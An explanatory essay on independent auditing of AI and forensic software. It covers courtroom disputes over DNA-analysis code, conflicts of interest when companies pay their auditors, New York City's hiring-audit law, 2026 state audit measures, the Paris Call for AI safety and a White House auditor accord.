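Criminal courts have already had to decide what to do with software that only its makers have tested. When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, analysts often can't separate the profiles by eye. Probabilistic genotyping software instead calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed / probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

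The program calculates a ratio for each of several places in the genome and multiplies the ratios together. If three places give 20, 10 and 0.05, the product is 10, meaning the data are ten times as probable if the defendant contributed as if they did not. If the program drops the third place, the result becomes 200. A jury would see only the final number, and nobody can check it against the truth, because the court is still trying to determine who left the DNA.

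IEEE's *Four Conditions for Building Trusted AI Systems* explains that courts have often admitted forensic software based on peer-reviewed articles that reported results only from developers or crime laboratories. Peer reviewers decide whether an article is of interest to scientists, but they don't test the program exhaustively or look for flaws that could affect one defendant. Defence teams that asked to inspect the software themselves were often refused.

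New York City's medical examiner developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to give the program's source code to the defence in one case. Lauren Kirchner reported for ProPublica in 2017 that the defence's expert had found that the program sometimes discarded data in ways its users might not have known about. The office defended the program. IEEE describes the case as a warning that developers under pressure may correct flaws in ways that could themselves produce wrong results.

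This matters even if the developers were honest. They had tested the program and believed in it, but they had also chosen the tests, and developers are unlikely to start by testing a shortcut that seems harmless to them. The defence's expert had a reason to look for it. Secrecy was less of an obstacle than companies often suggest. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court held that a defendant's experts could examine the code of TrueAllele, a commercial program, under an order that protected the owner's trade secrets.

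The comparison with AI audits has limits, since an expert can find a dropped calculation by reading source code but can learn very little from a language model's parameters. An expert for the defence also wants to find faults and is as partisan as the developer, but a court hears both sides. A customer with an audit report hears from only one examiner.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the company for income has a reason to look less carefully or soften its findings. Suppose an audit would discover a serious fault 90% of the time, but the auditor reports only half of what it discovers. The probability s that the audit reports an existing fault is then 45%, and the chance of a fault after a pass is about 12% instead of 2.4%.

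One reply is that auditors depend on their reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The case also weakens the reply, because the threat of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000.

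Experimental evidence suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual arrangement, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of the repeated measurements.

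AI audits have mostly not reached that stage. OpenAI paid for the credits that METR's investigators used in August, as Stan (2026) notes in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. This is less serious than a fee, since the credits covered the cost of analysis and weren't income for METR. But OpenAI also limited how fast the investigators could process text, and they repeatedly had to ask for higher limits. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

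Social ties and company control over publication can also threaten auditors' independence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports Chiodo's objection that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The lawyer Lilian Edwards still expects redactions to be a political and commercial question. A second outsider with access to the full text could rule on disputed redactions.

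### Shallow compliance

Even an honest, independent auditor can do little if the rules are lax. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could become a checkbox exercise, in which an auditor confirms that a company has a safety policy without finding out whether anyone follows it.

A New York City law in force since 2023 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year and to publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially helps or replaces human decisions. But employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, which can narrow the law's reach. When an employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is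 exempt or ignoring the law.

Three American states took steps towards outside audits of leading AI developers in 2026. According to Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on some of these measures, Illinois now requires an annual independent audit and has rules on access and publication. California will set standards for auditors and keep a register of them, and Virginia is studying a licensing system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

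### The Paris Call and the White House accord

International promises are weaker than the Illinois law. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and left out Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies.

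One passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and to independent outside evaluation. The paragraph on developers commits them only to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that already allows outsiders a few days of testing could say it complies.

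Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Judged by the five parts of an audit, this criticism is largely right. Signatories promise to make claims by publishing capabilities and known risks, and they promise examiners in some cases. The declaration leaves the common standard for later and attaches no consequence to a bad result. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further in September by calling for mandatory testing. But companies signed the Paris Call as well as governments, and signatories committed to publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let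 outsiders compare companies even without a penalty.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Google, Meta, SpaceX, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed, in a separate accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts at the December deadline may have no standards to audit against for the first month.
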